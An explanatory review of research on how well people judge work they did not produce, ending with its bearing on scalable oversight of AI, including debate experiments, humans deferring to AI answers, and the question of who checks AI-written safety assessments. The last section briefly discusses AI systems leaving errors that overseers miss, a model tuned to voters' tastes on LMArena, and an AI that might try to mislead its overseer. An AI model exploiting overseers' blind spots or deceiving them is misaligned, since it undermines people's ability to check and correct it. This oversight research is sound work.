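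Mathematics can have a similar effect. In 2012, Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts, from anthropology and sociology. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, 62% rated the abstract with the equation higher. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science and technology, only 46% did, about what one would expect if they ignored the equation. People in this second group were probably better able to see that the equation meant nothing, even though their fields were further from the subjects of the abstracts.

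Brain images influence readers less than people first thought. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in 2008 that students rated the reasoning in a faulty news article more highly when a brain scan appeared beside it, but Robert Michael and his colleagues later repeated the experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people and found almost no effect. When they combined their results with the original ones, a brain image raised ratings by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale. An image may have little effect because it contains no claim, whereas a sentence about the frontal lobes looks like part of the explanation.

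### Easy and difficult writing

In a 2012 experiment by Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues, people without medical training read short arguments for medical claims, some in plain language and others with unexplained technical terms. Those who read the plain versions agreed with the claims more and were more confident that they could decide without asking an expert. Scharrer and her colleagues found much the same in a 2017 study that compared articles written for the public with articles written for specialists.

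Readers can reasonably find an argument more convincing when they can follow it. But a plain article usually leaves out complications that a specialist would want to check, so readers may understand everything on the page and still know too little to judge the claim. The lay forecasters in Wang and colleagues' replication study also put the most trust in the abstracts they found clearest.

Difficult writing can also impress people. Armstrong had passages from management journals rewritten to be easier or harder to read without changing their content, and professors rated the research as more competent when the passage was harder. This is compatible with Scharrer's result because Scharrer's participants decided whether a claim was true, while Armstrong's professors rated the people who had done the research. A reader can think a clever person wrote a difficult paper without believing what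 it says.

Expertise protected Weisberg's neuroscientists but not Armstrong's professors, even though the professors were judging research in their own field. A likely reason is that the neuroscientists could see that the added sentences were irrelevant, while the professors had little to check because they had only a passage from the end of each paper. General education seems to help even less. Most of Dr. Fox's listeners had advanced degrees, as did everyone Eriksson tested. The people who resisted these cues mostly knew something about the particular content, such as game theory, neuroscience or equations.

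### Length, formatting and confidence in chatbot answers

People who use chatbots often face this problem, since they ask about things they don't know. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and his colleagues showed people questions along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

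The researchers then changed the wording so that the explanations expressed doubt when the model's internal probabilities were low and confidence when they were high. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone is therefore a useful cue if the model uses it only when it is usually right. In the original explanations, people could learn little from the tone about which answers to doubt.

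A confident tone can also hide errors from people who are paid to find them. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers in a more or less assertive style, then asked annotators to look for mistakes. The annotators noticed fewer of the factual errors in the more assertive answers.

On the website LMArena, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the same kind of formula as comparative judgement. In 2024, its researchers added a term for style:

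chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in quality + difference in style))

The style term combines differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, each with a weight estimated from the votes. Length had by far the largest weight. If two models were equally good, an answer that was longer by one standard deviation of the length difference would win about 56% of the time. Headings, lists and bold type each added less than one percentage point. In 2025, LMArena made the adjusted ranking its default.

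The adjustment counts the whole advantage of longer answers as style, an assumption that can't be tested from votes alone. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains more useful information. To separate the two, someone would have to add padding to some answers at random, as Ware and Williams did with their lectures.

In April 2025, Meta adapted a model's answers to the voters. It entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which gave long, cheerful answers full of emojis and reached second place. The version that Meta later released to the public came in at about 32nd. Adjusting for style had moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so counting words and headings evidently missed much of what people liked about it. Some of that may have been real quality, but that would not explain why Meta left it out of the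 public version.

### Choosing between two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. She can't check their main claims, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she may have: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, appraisals such as degrees and prizes, signs of bias, and the experts' past record.

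A layperson who can't follow an expert's argument can sometimes still see how well the expert defends it in debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, that is some evidence in favor of the first. Goldman warns, however, that quick, smooth replies may only show skill at debating.

Other experts' opinions are stronger evidence if the experts formed them independently. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and experts endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the chance to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If the second expert always repeats the first one's opinion, the chance stays at 80%, and a hundred more experts doing the same wouldn't change it. A novice who counts how many experts agree therefore also needs to know something about how they formed their views.

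Degrees and prizes reflect the judgement of people who could check the work, but the novice has to trust whoever awarded or reported them. Dr. Fox's listeners followed Goldman's recommendation when they relied on the organisers' introduction, which was false. Signs of bias can be easier for an outsider to find. In a 1999 review of economic studies of cancer drugs, Mark Friedberg and his colleagues found that 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so the difference doesn't prove that their studies were wrong, but a novice would be sensible to trust a favourable company-funded study less.

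Goldman is most hopeful about past records. A novice can't work out when the next solar eclipse will happen, but she can see whether an astronomer's prediction comes true. After enough correct predictions, she has good reason to believe the astronomer about things she can't check. The chess players in Lebanon had this kind of evidence in their adviser's rating. Such a record is harder to build in teaching or art authentication, where outcomes come late.

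Like degrees and prizes, surface cues can be evidence of quality if they are more common in good work than in bad. Suppose that half the people who offer advice on a subject are competent, and that 80% of the competent ones explain themselves fluently, compared with 40% of the rest. A fluent adviser is then competent two times in three, so a novice has good reason to prefer one. But if coaching or a writing program makes 80% of the incompetent advisers fluent too, a fluent adviser is competent only half the time, and fluency no longer helps the novice choose.

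## Does having done the work make someone a better judge of it?

Comparing experts with beginners can't separate the effect of doing the work from that of having seen a lot of it. A more informative comparison is between people who do the work and people who have watched it about as much without doing it. Few researchers have managed this, and most of them studied sport.

Even then, a difference may arise either because practice improved people's judgement or because those who were already the best judges became good at the work.

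### Predicting free throws

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) tested 10 professional players, 10 "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and 10 students who had never played. The players trained for about seven hours a week, and the watchers spent about eight hours a week watching basketball. Everyone saw films of a professional taking free throws. Each film stopped at one of 10 moments between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds, and the ball left the shooter's hand at about 0.8 seconds. Viewers predicted the outcome of each shot by answering "in", "out" or "I don't know".

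| Group | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% |

When players gave a definite answer, they were right about 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the watchers and 80% for the novices. The players' advantage was clear before the ball left the shooter's hand. The watchers gave more definite answers than the novices, but about two thirds of the extra answers were wrong. The difference between watchers and novices could be due to chance, but there is no sign that years of watching helped.

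Aglioti and colleagues concluded that seeing without doing is not enough for excellence. But the coaches had played basketball and had stopped about nine years earlier on average, so the study partly compares current players with former ones. If playing had made the coaches permanently better at reading a shot, the watchers would probably have done better. The watchers were also about nine years older than the players, which could matter when a film lasts half a second.

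Talent could explain the result just as well as practice. A player who can tell early that a shot will miss gets more rebounds, so teams may have picked these professionals partly because they read shots well.

In a second experiment, the researchers used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how ready people's hand muscles were to move while they watched the shots. Only the players' hand muscles responded more to misses than to hits at the moment of release. The only difference the researchers found between the shooter's movements in hits and misses at that moment was the angle of his little finger. This suggests that players use their own knowledge of the movement when they watch it, but it doesn't show how they acquired that knowledge.

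Predicting a free throw is also an unusual kind of judging, because anyone can see a second later whether the shot went in.

### Gymnastics judges and a blindfold

Only some gymnastics judges can perform the movements they score. In *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, Pizzera, Möller and Plessner asked 35 judges to score videos of 21 gymnasts on the vault. Judges with a higher licence did better, but those who could do the vault did no better than those who couldn't. The judges who could do the vault did look more at the gymnasts' feet, and in other ways their eye movements resembled those of the judges with a higher licence.

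In an earlier study, 58 judges scored 31 gymnasts on the balance beam, and those who could perform the skill themselves judged it better. Perhaps being able to do a skill helps more on the beam than on the vault, or perhaps the later study was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers did not decide who learned the skill in either study. Judges who can do it have probably spent more time in gyms, so they would have watched more gymnastics as well as done more.

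To test whether physical practice alone improves perception, researchers can teach people a movement without letting them see it. In *Nonvisual motor training influences biological motion perception*, Casile and Giese (2006) blindfolded people and taught them an unfamiliar upper-body movement using only speech and touch. Before and after training, the participants tried to recognise patterns of walking from moving points of light. Their recognition improved only for the movement they had learned.

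This is good evidence that practice caused the improvement. Talent can't explain why the same people did better afterwards, and familiarity with the test should have helped with the other movements too. Participants who performed the movement more accurately also recognised it better, although that could be because some people are good at both.

The blindfold did not stop people from picturing the movement. According to *How doing affects seeing* (2006), Casile and Giese suggested that the training might have worked through this mental imagery, in which case vividly imagining a movement might help as much as doing it. Recognising a movement is also easier than judging how well someone performs it, since most people can recognise a cartwheel but far fewer could score one.

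### Circus creators and their managers

In the circus, creators devise the acts and managers decide which ones to put in a show, so the two groups' judgment can be compared. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, asked each of 339 circus professionals to watch ten videos of new acts and predict how much audiences would like, share and financially support each act. Berg then compared these predictions with the responses of more than 13,000 audience members.

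Creators forecast the success of other people's novel circus acts more accurately than managers did. Managers tended to underrate unusual acts and prefer conventional ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, managers were no more accurate than the general public, and people who both created and managed fell between creators and managers. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that on one measure, people from outside the circus beat the managers.

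Most of the managers had once been creators (Lee, 2016), so having done the work in the past was not enough to make someone a better judge. Berg thinks managers lose their openness to new ideas because their job is to compare each act with past successes, while creators keep looking for new possibilities. But the creators who became managers may have had more conventional tastes to begin with.

Berg therefore ran an experiment in which he assigned the roles at random. Some people thought of new products, and others described criteria for judging new products. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already rated. Those who had thought of products were more likely to rank the best idea first.

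Random assignment makes differences in talent an unlikely explanation. But nobody became a skilled inventor during the experiment, so the difference must have come from what people had just been thinking about. Writing down criteria may have made people worse judges, rather than inventing products making them better ones. The best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so anything that made people favor novelty would have helped them. The same preference would hurt their judgment when the best idea is conventional, and some of the unusual circus acts did badly with audiences.

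Creators overestimated how well their own acts would do. Those with a strong record of success were especially bad at assessing acts. Berg found that creators lost some of their advantage over managers if their own poor ideas had succeeded anyway, presumably because they had learned the wrong lesson from a lucky success.

People can also misjudge which of their own ideas is best. In five other experiments, participants ranked their rough ideas before developing them, and the idea they had ranked second tended to turn out best.

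### Learning to talk like a physicist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans believe a person can learn to judge a field's work without ever doing it. They call this ability interactional expertise, which means fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they accept that a community could not develop such a language unless some of its members did the work. But they argue that an individual can pick up the understanding that goes with it by talking to those members for long enough, and can then make technical judgements as well as the members do. They think peer reviewers depend on this ability, as do sports coaches who never played.

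Collins is their best-known example. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years going to their conferences and talking physics over meals. He could not do the calculations or help build the detectors.

To test Collins's understanding, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers and tried to work out which were Collins's. Seven said they couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. This kind of test is called an imitation game, after the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence.

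The rules made the test easier for Collins. Collins and Evans explain that they banned mathematical questions and removed obvious signs of each person's style. The test also compared him with only one physicist. It shows that he could talk about the subject convincingly, which is a form of producing, but he did not have to judge anything.

Another of their imitation games shows why someone can talk well about a subject but judge it poorly. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), colour-blind people passed as people with normal colour vision because they had spent their lives among people who talk about colours. But someone who can't tell red from green would still be a poor judge of whether a red sleeve matches a red collar.

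Collins came closer to judging in 2000, when he argued with Barry Barish, who was in charge of building LIGO, a pair of detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the level LIGO needed, and that LIGO's longer arms would provide the rest of the sensitivity it required. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the detector that LIGO would need. It had not. Barish agreed that adding power recycling could bring new sources of noise, but said this noise would be a technical nuisance and not a fundamental problem.

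Collins had found a real gap in Barish's argument, partly by drawing on a dissenting LIGO scientist's criticisms. Deciding whether the gap mattered was a different task, and the two men kept arguing about whether it did.

### Marking the physicists' answers

In 2015, Collins took a second test, which, unlike the first, included judging. He and several other people answered eight new questions (Collins, 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*). Various markers, including Collins, then scored each of the shuffled answers from 1 to 4, so a person's total could be at most 32. The table gives the average total for each group. The astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and the "informed" social scientists knew Collins's research.

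| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by informed social scientists | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 19 |
| Astronomers | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 11 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 20 |

Collins was a harsh marker, but he separated the specialists from the astronomers at least as clearly as the specialists did (by 10 points, compared with their 8). The informed social scientists could not answer the questions well, but they marked the specialists four points above the astronomers and seven above their own group. This looks like a positive judging gap, though there were only two informed social scientists. The other social scientists gave everyone about the same mark.

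Skill in a neighbouring field was little help. Collins later asked two physicists from another university, who worked on optics and particle physics, to mark the answers. One clearly preferred the specialists' answers to everyone else's, including Collins's, but the other's marks were close to random.

Collins gave himself 28 and the specialists 23. After four months he recognised only two of his own answers, but he still agreed with the others. One question asked what kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins was thinking mainly of wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins gave the specialists lower marks because their answers reflected the newer view, which he didn't know about.

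Dunning's graders, who compared other people's answers with their own, also had trouble recognising someone who knew more than they did. Collins had fallen out of touch with the field when he made his mistake, so a retired physicist might well have made it too.

Collins is only one sociologist who spent a decade with physicists, and he may have an unusual gift for physics, so his case can't show what most people could learn this way. Other research suggests that people more deeply involved in the practical work understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that these people also hear more of the talk that goes with the work. That is a fair objection, but it also means that hardly anyone hears as much of the talk as Collins did without doing the work.

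Collins also learned whom physicists trusted. In 1996, Joe Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost credibility, published a paper linking his results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists what they thought of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. To an outsider the paper looked like it might deserve a Nobel Prize, but physicists ignored it because of its author. An outsider could learn whom physicists trust by spending time with them, without doing any physics, but this knowledge doesn't help in checking a paper by someone unknown.

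### Great players as coaches

Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011), in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 68 head coaches in NBA basketball between 1996 and 2003. Teams whose coach had been an all-star player won 53.3% of their games, compared with 48.8% for other former NBA players and 44.5% for coaches who had never played in the league. The difference between all-stars and coaches who had never played in the league is about seven wins in a full season.

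Teams coached by former NBA players still did better after Goodall and colleagues adjusted for player pay and lasting differences between teams. These adjustments help rule out the possibility that better teams simply hired more famous coaches. When a team changed coach, its winning percentage rose by an average of three points or more if the new coach had played in the NBA, and fell by about two points if he hadn't.

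Later studies found a smaller advantage. Using three decades of data, Zhou, He and Deng (2024) found in *Why do leaders matter?* that former players did not win significantly more regular-season games as coaches, though they did better in the playoffs. *The longitudinal validity of performance-based promotion in the NBA* (2024) found only a weak relationship between how well people had played and how well they coached.

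These comparisons include only people teams hired. Someone who never played in the NBA probably had to show exceptional talent as a coach to get the job, while a former star could be hired for his fame. That would make playing experience look less useful than it is. The bias could also run the other way, because an unusually good understanding of the game could make the same person both a great player and a good coach.

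A coach's results also depend on much more than judgement. An excellent judge of players can still lose games because they don't listen to him. *Where the Stars Still Shine* (2022) attributes former stars' success as coaches to being role models for their players and to training and motivating them better. But Zhou and colleagues report that coaches who had played as guards, the players who usually direct a team's attack, made better strategic decisions, which is closer to judging.

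### What producers can get wrong

Producers may have reasons to mark down other people's work. Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing (2016) had people make images and review one another's for an exhibition. When they competed, their reviews became less fair and they agreed less with one another. A critic who doesn't paint isn't competing with the painters he reviews, though he may be friends with some of them. Berg's creators judged each other's acts well, but they were making forecasts for a researcher and had little to gain from marking down a rival.

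People who work in one style may also prefer it in other people's work, or stop noticing its faults, as winemakers can with a "cellar palate". Danielle Li (2017) found that reviewers of American medical research grants were biased in favour of proposals in their own area, but were also better at telling which of those proposals were good. On balance, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

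Skilled people also forget what beginners find difficult. Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people to predict how long novices would take to complete a task, and those with more experience of it made worse predictions. They underestimated the time, even when she used techniques meant to correct this. In one experiment, Hinds controlled how much experience people had, so experience itself seems to have caused the worse predictions. An engineer can check whether the instructions for a machine are correct, but someone who learned to use it last month may be a better judge of whether a beginner could follow them.

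## What does the human evidence say about people overseeing more capable AI?

If an AI system can do work that no person can do, no human overseer will have done that work. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a person or system check the work of a more capable system and decide whether to accept it. Many of them hope that judging work is easier than producing it, which would make such oversight possible. People who argue for and against this idea both rely heavily on everyday examples of people judging each other's work.

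### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that in many fields, evaluating work is easier than generating it. He wanted AI systems to do alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it. One of his arguments comes from computer science. Problems in the class NP have solutions that a computer can check quickly, such as a completed sudoku. Most computer scientists believe some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check.

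Leike also points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Companies spend much less time assessing an employee than the employee spends working, and NeurIPS reviewers together spend perhaps 12 hours on a paper that took over 1,000 hours to produce. Leike gives exceptions too: writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and buyers of nutritional supplements can't find out what is in them without a laboratory.

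John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. A commenter gives the simpler example that it is easy to multiply two large primes but very hard to tell whether a large number is the product of two primes.

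In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that buyers often miss faults in what they buy. He expects that if he picked a random object in his house and studied it closely, he would usually find it bad in some way he would have paid to avoid. A badly placed desk and screen, for instance, can give him a sore neck hours later without his knowing why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem, because they won't know what to look for. He makes a similar point about outsourced code, which may take as much work to check for security holes as to write.

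Several people replied that none of this makes judging as hard as producing. A buyer may not foresee that a chair will hurt her neck, but she can tell whether it is comfortable to sit on, and she would probably make a worse one herself. People often choose badly when they buy from others, but they are still better off than if they made everything themselves, and much the same is true of hiring.

Wentworth replies that his argument needs only one property that is both hard to check and necessary for safety. His claim about chairs therefore matters less than it first seems. A household can tolerate a hundred slightly bad purchases, but an overseer may not be able to recover from one bad decision about a dangerous AI system.

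In the most promising reply to Wentworth, one commenter accepts that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but thinks it is usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out, if necessary by attacking the program. Overseers could therefore use other AI systems to look for holes. Another commenter objects that it is much harder to confirm that no holes remain.

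Leike himself doubts that people can judge alignment research unaided. In the discussion of his earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he says it is probably false that people could avoid ever accepting a bad alignment proposal. He is fairly optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

Leike adds that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than catching every good one, since an AI can always produce more. The rarer good proposals are, the more careful an overseer has to be. If one proposal in 100 is good, and she accepts half of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, only about one in 21 of the proposals she accepts will be good. To raise that to about five in six, she would have to accept no more than one in a thousand of the bad ones.

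### How well the everyday examples hold up

Leike's sports example works best for judging results. Spectators know who is winning a football match because the rules provide a score. Judging the play itself is harder. Although coaches and sports journalists watched a lot of basketball, they predicted the outcomes of free throws much less accurately than professional players did.

His example of employees has better support. Two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate at about 0.65, so promotions need not be random. But supervisors can agree and still be wrong, and circus managers predicted audiences' reactions no better than the general public did.

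Leike also cites the NeurIPS review experiment, in which two committees agreed on 77% of decisions. But they rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on 65% by choosing at random. He adds that the committees agreed 94% of the time about which papers deserved special presentations, but this figure apparently includes the hundreds of papers that neither committee chose, and random choices would have produced about the same level of agreement.

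Reviewers still learned something about each paper in roughly 1% of the time it took to write. That figure excludes the years they had spent learning to do research. A commenter on Leike's earlier essay makes a similar point about AES, a widely used cipher, guessing that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher.

Nobody seems to have tested Wentworth's claim about household goods on a random sample of products. He agrees that the claim is testable but says a test would take a lot of work, since someone would have to study many different products in depth. The wine research gives his claim some support. In blind tastings, people without training enjoyed expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones, so many buyers are probably paying for something they can't taste. But they can tell whether they like a bottle, and choose another next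 time if they don't.

The evidence on the reply about bugs is mixed. Caputo and Dunning's psychology students evidently accepted that the flaws they had missed were real once the researchers pointed them out. But when two NeurIPS committees disagreed about a paper, senior reviewers hardly ever thought the other committee was right, even though one committee had sometimes found a serious error that the other missed.

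Wentworth argues that ordinary people often can't recognise a flaw in an argument even when a lawyer points it out, and he cites the unreliability of juries as evidence. A commenter on his post replied that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as not understanding the legal standard or deciding to ignore it. Jury errors are therefore weak evidence for his claim unless researchers separate those causes.

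### Judging or deferring

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that participants had too little time to read in full. People who talked to the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Participants said they cross-examined the model, so the experiment seemed to show that people could oversee a system with more knowledge than they had.

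Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggested a less encouraging explanation: people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On the factual questions, people who got the answer right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and people did best when they sent none.

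Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. If she copies the model only when she doesn't know, she scores 72% (30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%). She beats the model without judging any of its answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives her 96.5%, which is hardly better than copying it every time. If a tenth of what she thinks she knows is wrong, she scores 93.5%, which is worse than copying it every time.

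The transcripts don't prove that people followed this strategy, because they may also have sent more messages about harder questions. On the story questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Hardly anyone could have known those answers beforehand, so any benefit from the model on these questions must have a different explanation.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

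In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to a language model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half the freelancers also got advice from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

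| What people had | Their final accuracy | Accuracy from copying the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with the AI | 69% | 75% |
| A conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, online research and advice on checking | 73% | 75% |

None of the groups scored higher than they would have by copying the AI, and the people in the first row did significantly worse. The freelancers each spent about 16 hours on research, but it did not improve their scores. The chess players in Lebanon also received advice that was right 75% of the time, but scored far lower because they kept so many of their own answers.

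Recchia and colleagues describe a review of 106 earlier experiments that fits these results. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

Participants could have had some ability to judge the AI and still scored no better than by copying it. With two possible answers, overruling the AI raises a person's score only if

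share of wrong answers overruled / share of right answers overruled > AI's accuracy / (1 − AI's accuracy)

When an AI is right 75% of the time, a human overseer improves on its accuracy only if she overrules its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones. An overseer who overruled 30% of the wrong answers and 11% of the right ones would clearly have some ability to tell them apart, but she would score 74%, slightly worse than the AI alone. If the AI were right 95% of the time, she would have to overrule wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate of right ones. So as the AI improves, the overseer has to get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or her corrections will do more harm than good.

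The freelancers had some of this ability. They moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong, by a factor of about two in the odds. But their research still made them more confident in the wrong answers. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and one wrote that there was no choice but to lean towards its answer.

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but only weak evidence if the search would probably have missed an error anyway. Suppose a person's research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If she starts out 75% confident in an answer, her confidence should rise only to 80% when she finds no contradiction and fall to 33% when she finds one. Her average confidence in the wrong answers should end up at about 66%, down from 75%.

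On average, the freelancers instead became more confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. However, GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers, all to questions that had misled it. The websites people found may also have been misleading.

GPT-4's advice on checking was not much help. Experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions for the 12 questions it had got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Arguments for both sides seem more useful. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* reports that, in the first experiment, these arguments made people more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong.

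### One adviser or two

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a fuller version of this idea on claims about COVID-19. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge the truth of each claim before and after hearing from AI advisers, which cited sources. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question either. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

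The debates raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while sessions with one adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debates than after sessions with one adviser. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

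Debate also made people's stated confidence more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for the single adviser. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so confidence was only slightly informative even after a debate. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

The single adviser did so badly partly because the researchers made it argue for the wrong side about half the time. Participants ended up agreeing with it in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent.

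These figures also suggest when debate would stop being worthwhile. If people responded the same way to an adviser who was right 70% of the time, they would score about 70% whether they judged its arguments, copied its answers or decided after a debate. With a better adviser, copying would beat debate. This is only a rough guide, because people might respond differently if they knew how reliable the adviser was. But Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading AI model that chose which answer to defend.

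However, average accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight. Someone who copies the answers of an AI that is right 99% of the time will score 99%, but she will catch none of its errors, including the most dangerous.

### When nobody knows the answer

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about work where nobody knows them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even without trying to sabotage the work.

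Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can test an AI's honesty in a laboratory, but they can't safely test it by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Somebody has to judge how well the laboratory result predicts what the AI would do if it had that chance.

Another such task is combining evidence from studies that share the same assumptions. Suppose an AI is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and it passes five tests. A safe AI would pass each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, the AI now has a 99.6% chance of being safe. If they all depend on one assumption, so that an AI that passes one passes them all, the chance is only 75%. An overseer could check each test correctly and still be far too confident by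 treating the tests as independent.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones. Training an AI on human approval tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they miss. AI systems can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an AI doing research might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing the test's purpose to the system taking it. An AI's work may also depend on arguments that people can't follow.

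This is mostly an argument about future research, not an experimental result, but some of it fits what has already happened on LMArena, where Meta entered a model tuned to voters' tastes. The argument also doesn't apply equally to all alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and suggests using that work to help automate the rest. Proof assistants can already check proofs that no person has read, though people still have to decide whether a theorem about safety expresses the property they need.

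### Where the comparison with human judges strains

The skill gap between an overseer and an AI may be much larger than in most of the human studies. Students who mark each other's essays have taken the same course, and conference reviewers write papers themselves. Recchia's freelancers are a closer comparison. Before they saw GPT-4's answer, their average confidence in the correct option was equivalent to about 54%, so they had almost no knowledge of their own to judge it with. But a more capable system isn't necessarily better at everything. The amateur who beat a top Go program could see a danger to the program's stones that it missed.

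Overseers may also have less chance to learn from their mistakes. A programmer can find some mistakes within minutes by running the code, but others take much longer to show. A commenter on Wentworth's post lists zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the technologies that looked good until people had built and sold them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment researchers can't rely on discovering mistakes this way, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. Overseers could still practise on problems with known answers, as art authenticators could, but these may be easier than the problems that matter.

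Adding judges helped essay markers and wine panels because their errors were partly independent. It should help human overseers for the same reason, but AI systems can produce far more work than any group of people has time to read. AI judges could read that much. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, AI judges with human-like profiles got 78.5% of the claims right after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. But copies of one model share the same training, so using ten of them may add little to using one.

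Most of the people who judged essays, wines and papers had little reason to fear deception, but an AI system might try to mislead its overseer, as van Meegeren misled Bredius.

However, most human judges worked without help, and an overseer need not. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws in a piece of work when a language model wrote criticisms of it for them, though the task was not hard. Help with doing the work, rather than checking it, can leave the checker with less understanding of it. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that a programmer who changes an unfamiliar program by hand has to understand it first. If an AI makes the change, she can approve it without understanding the program.
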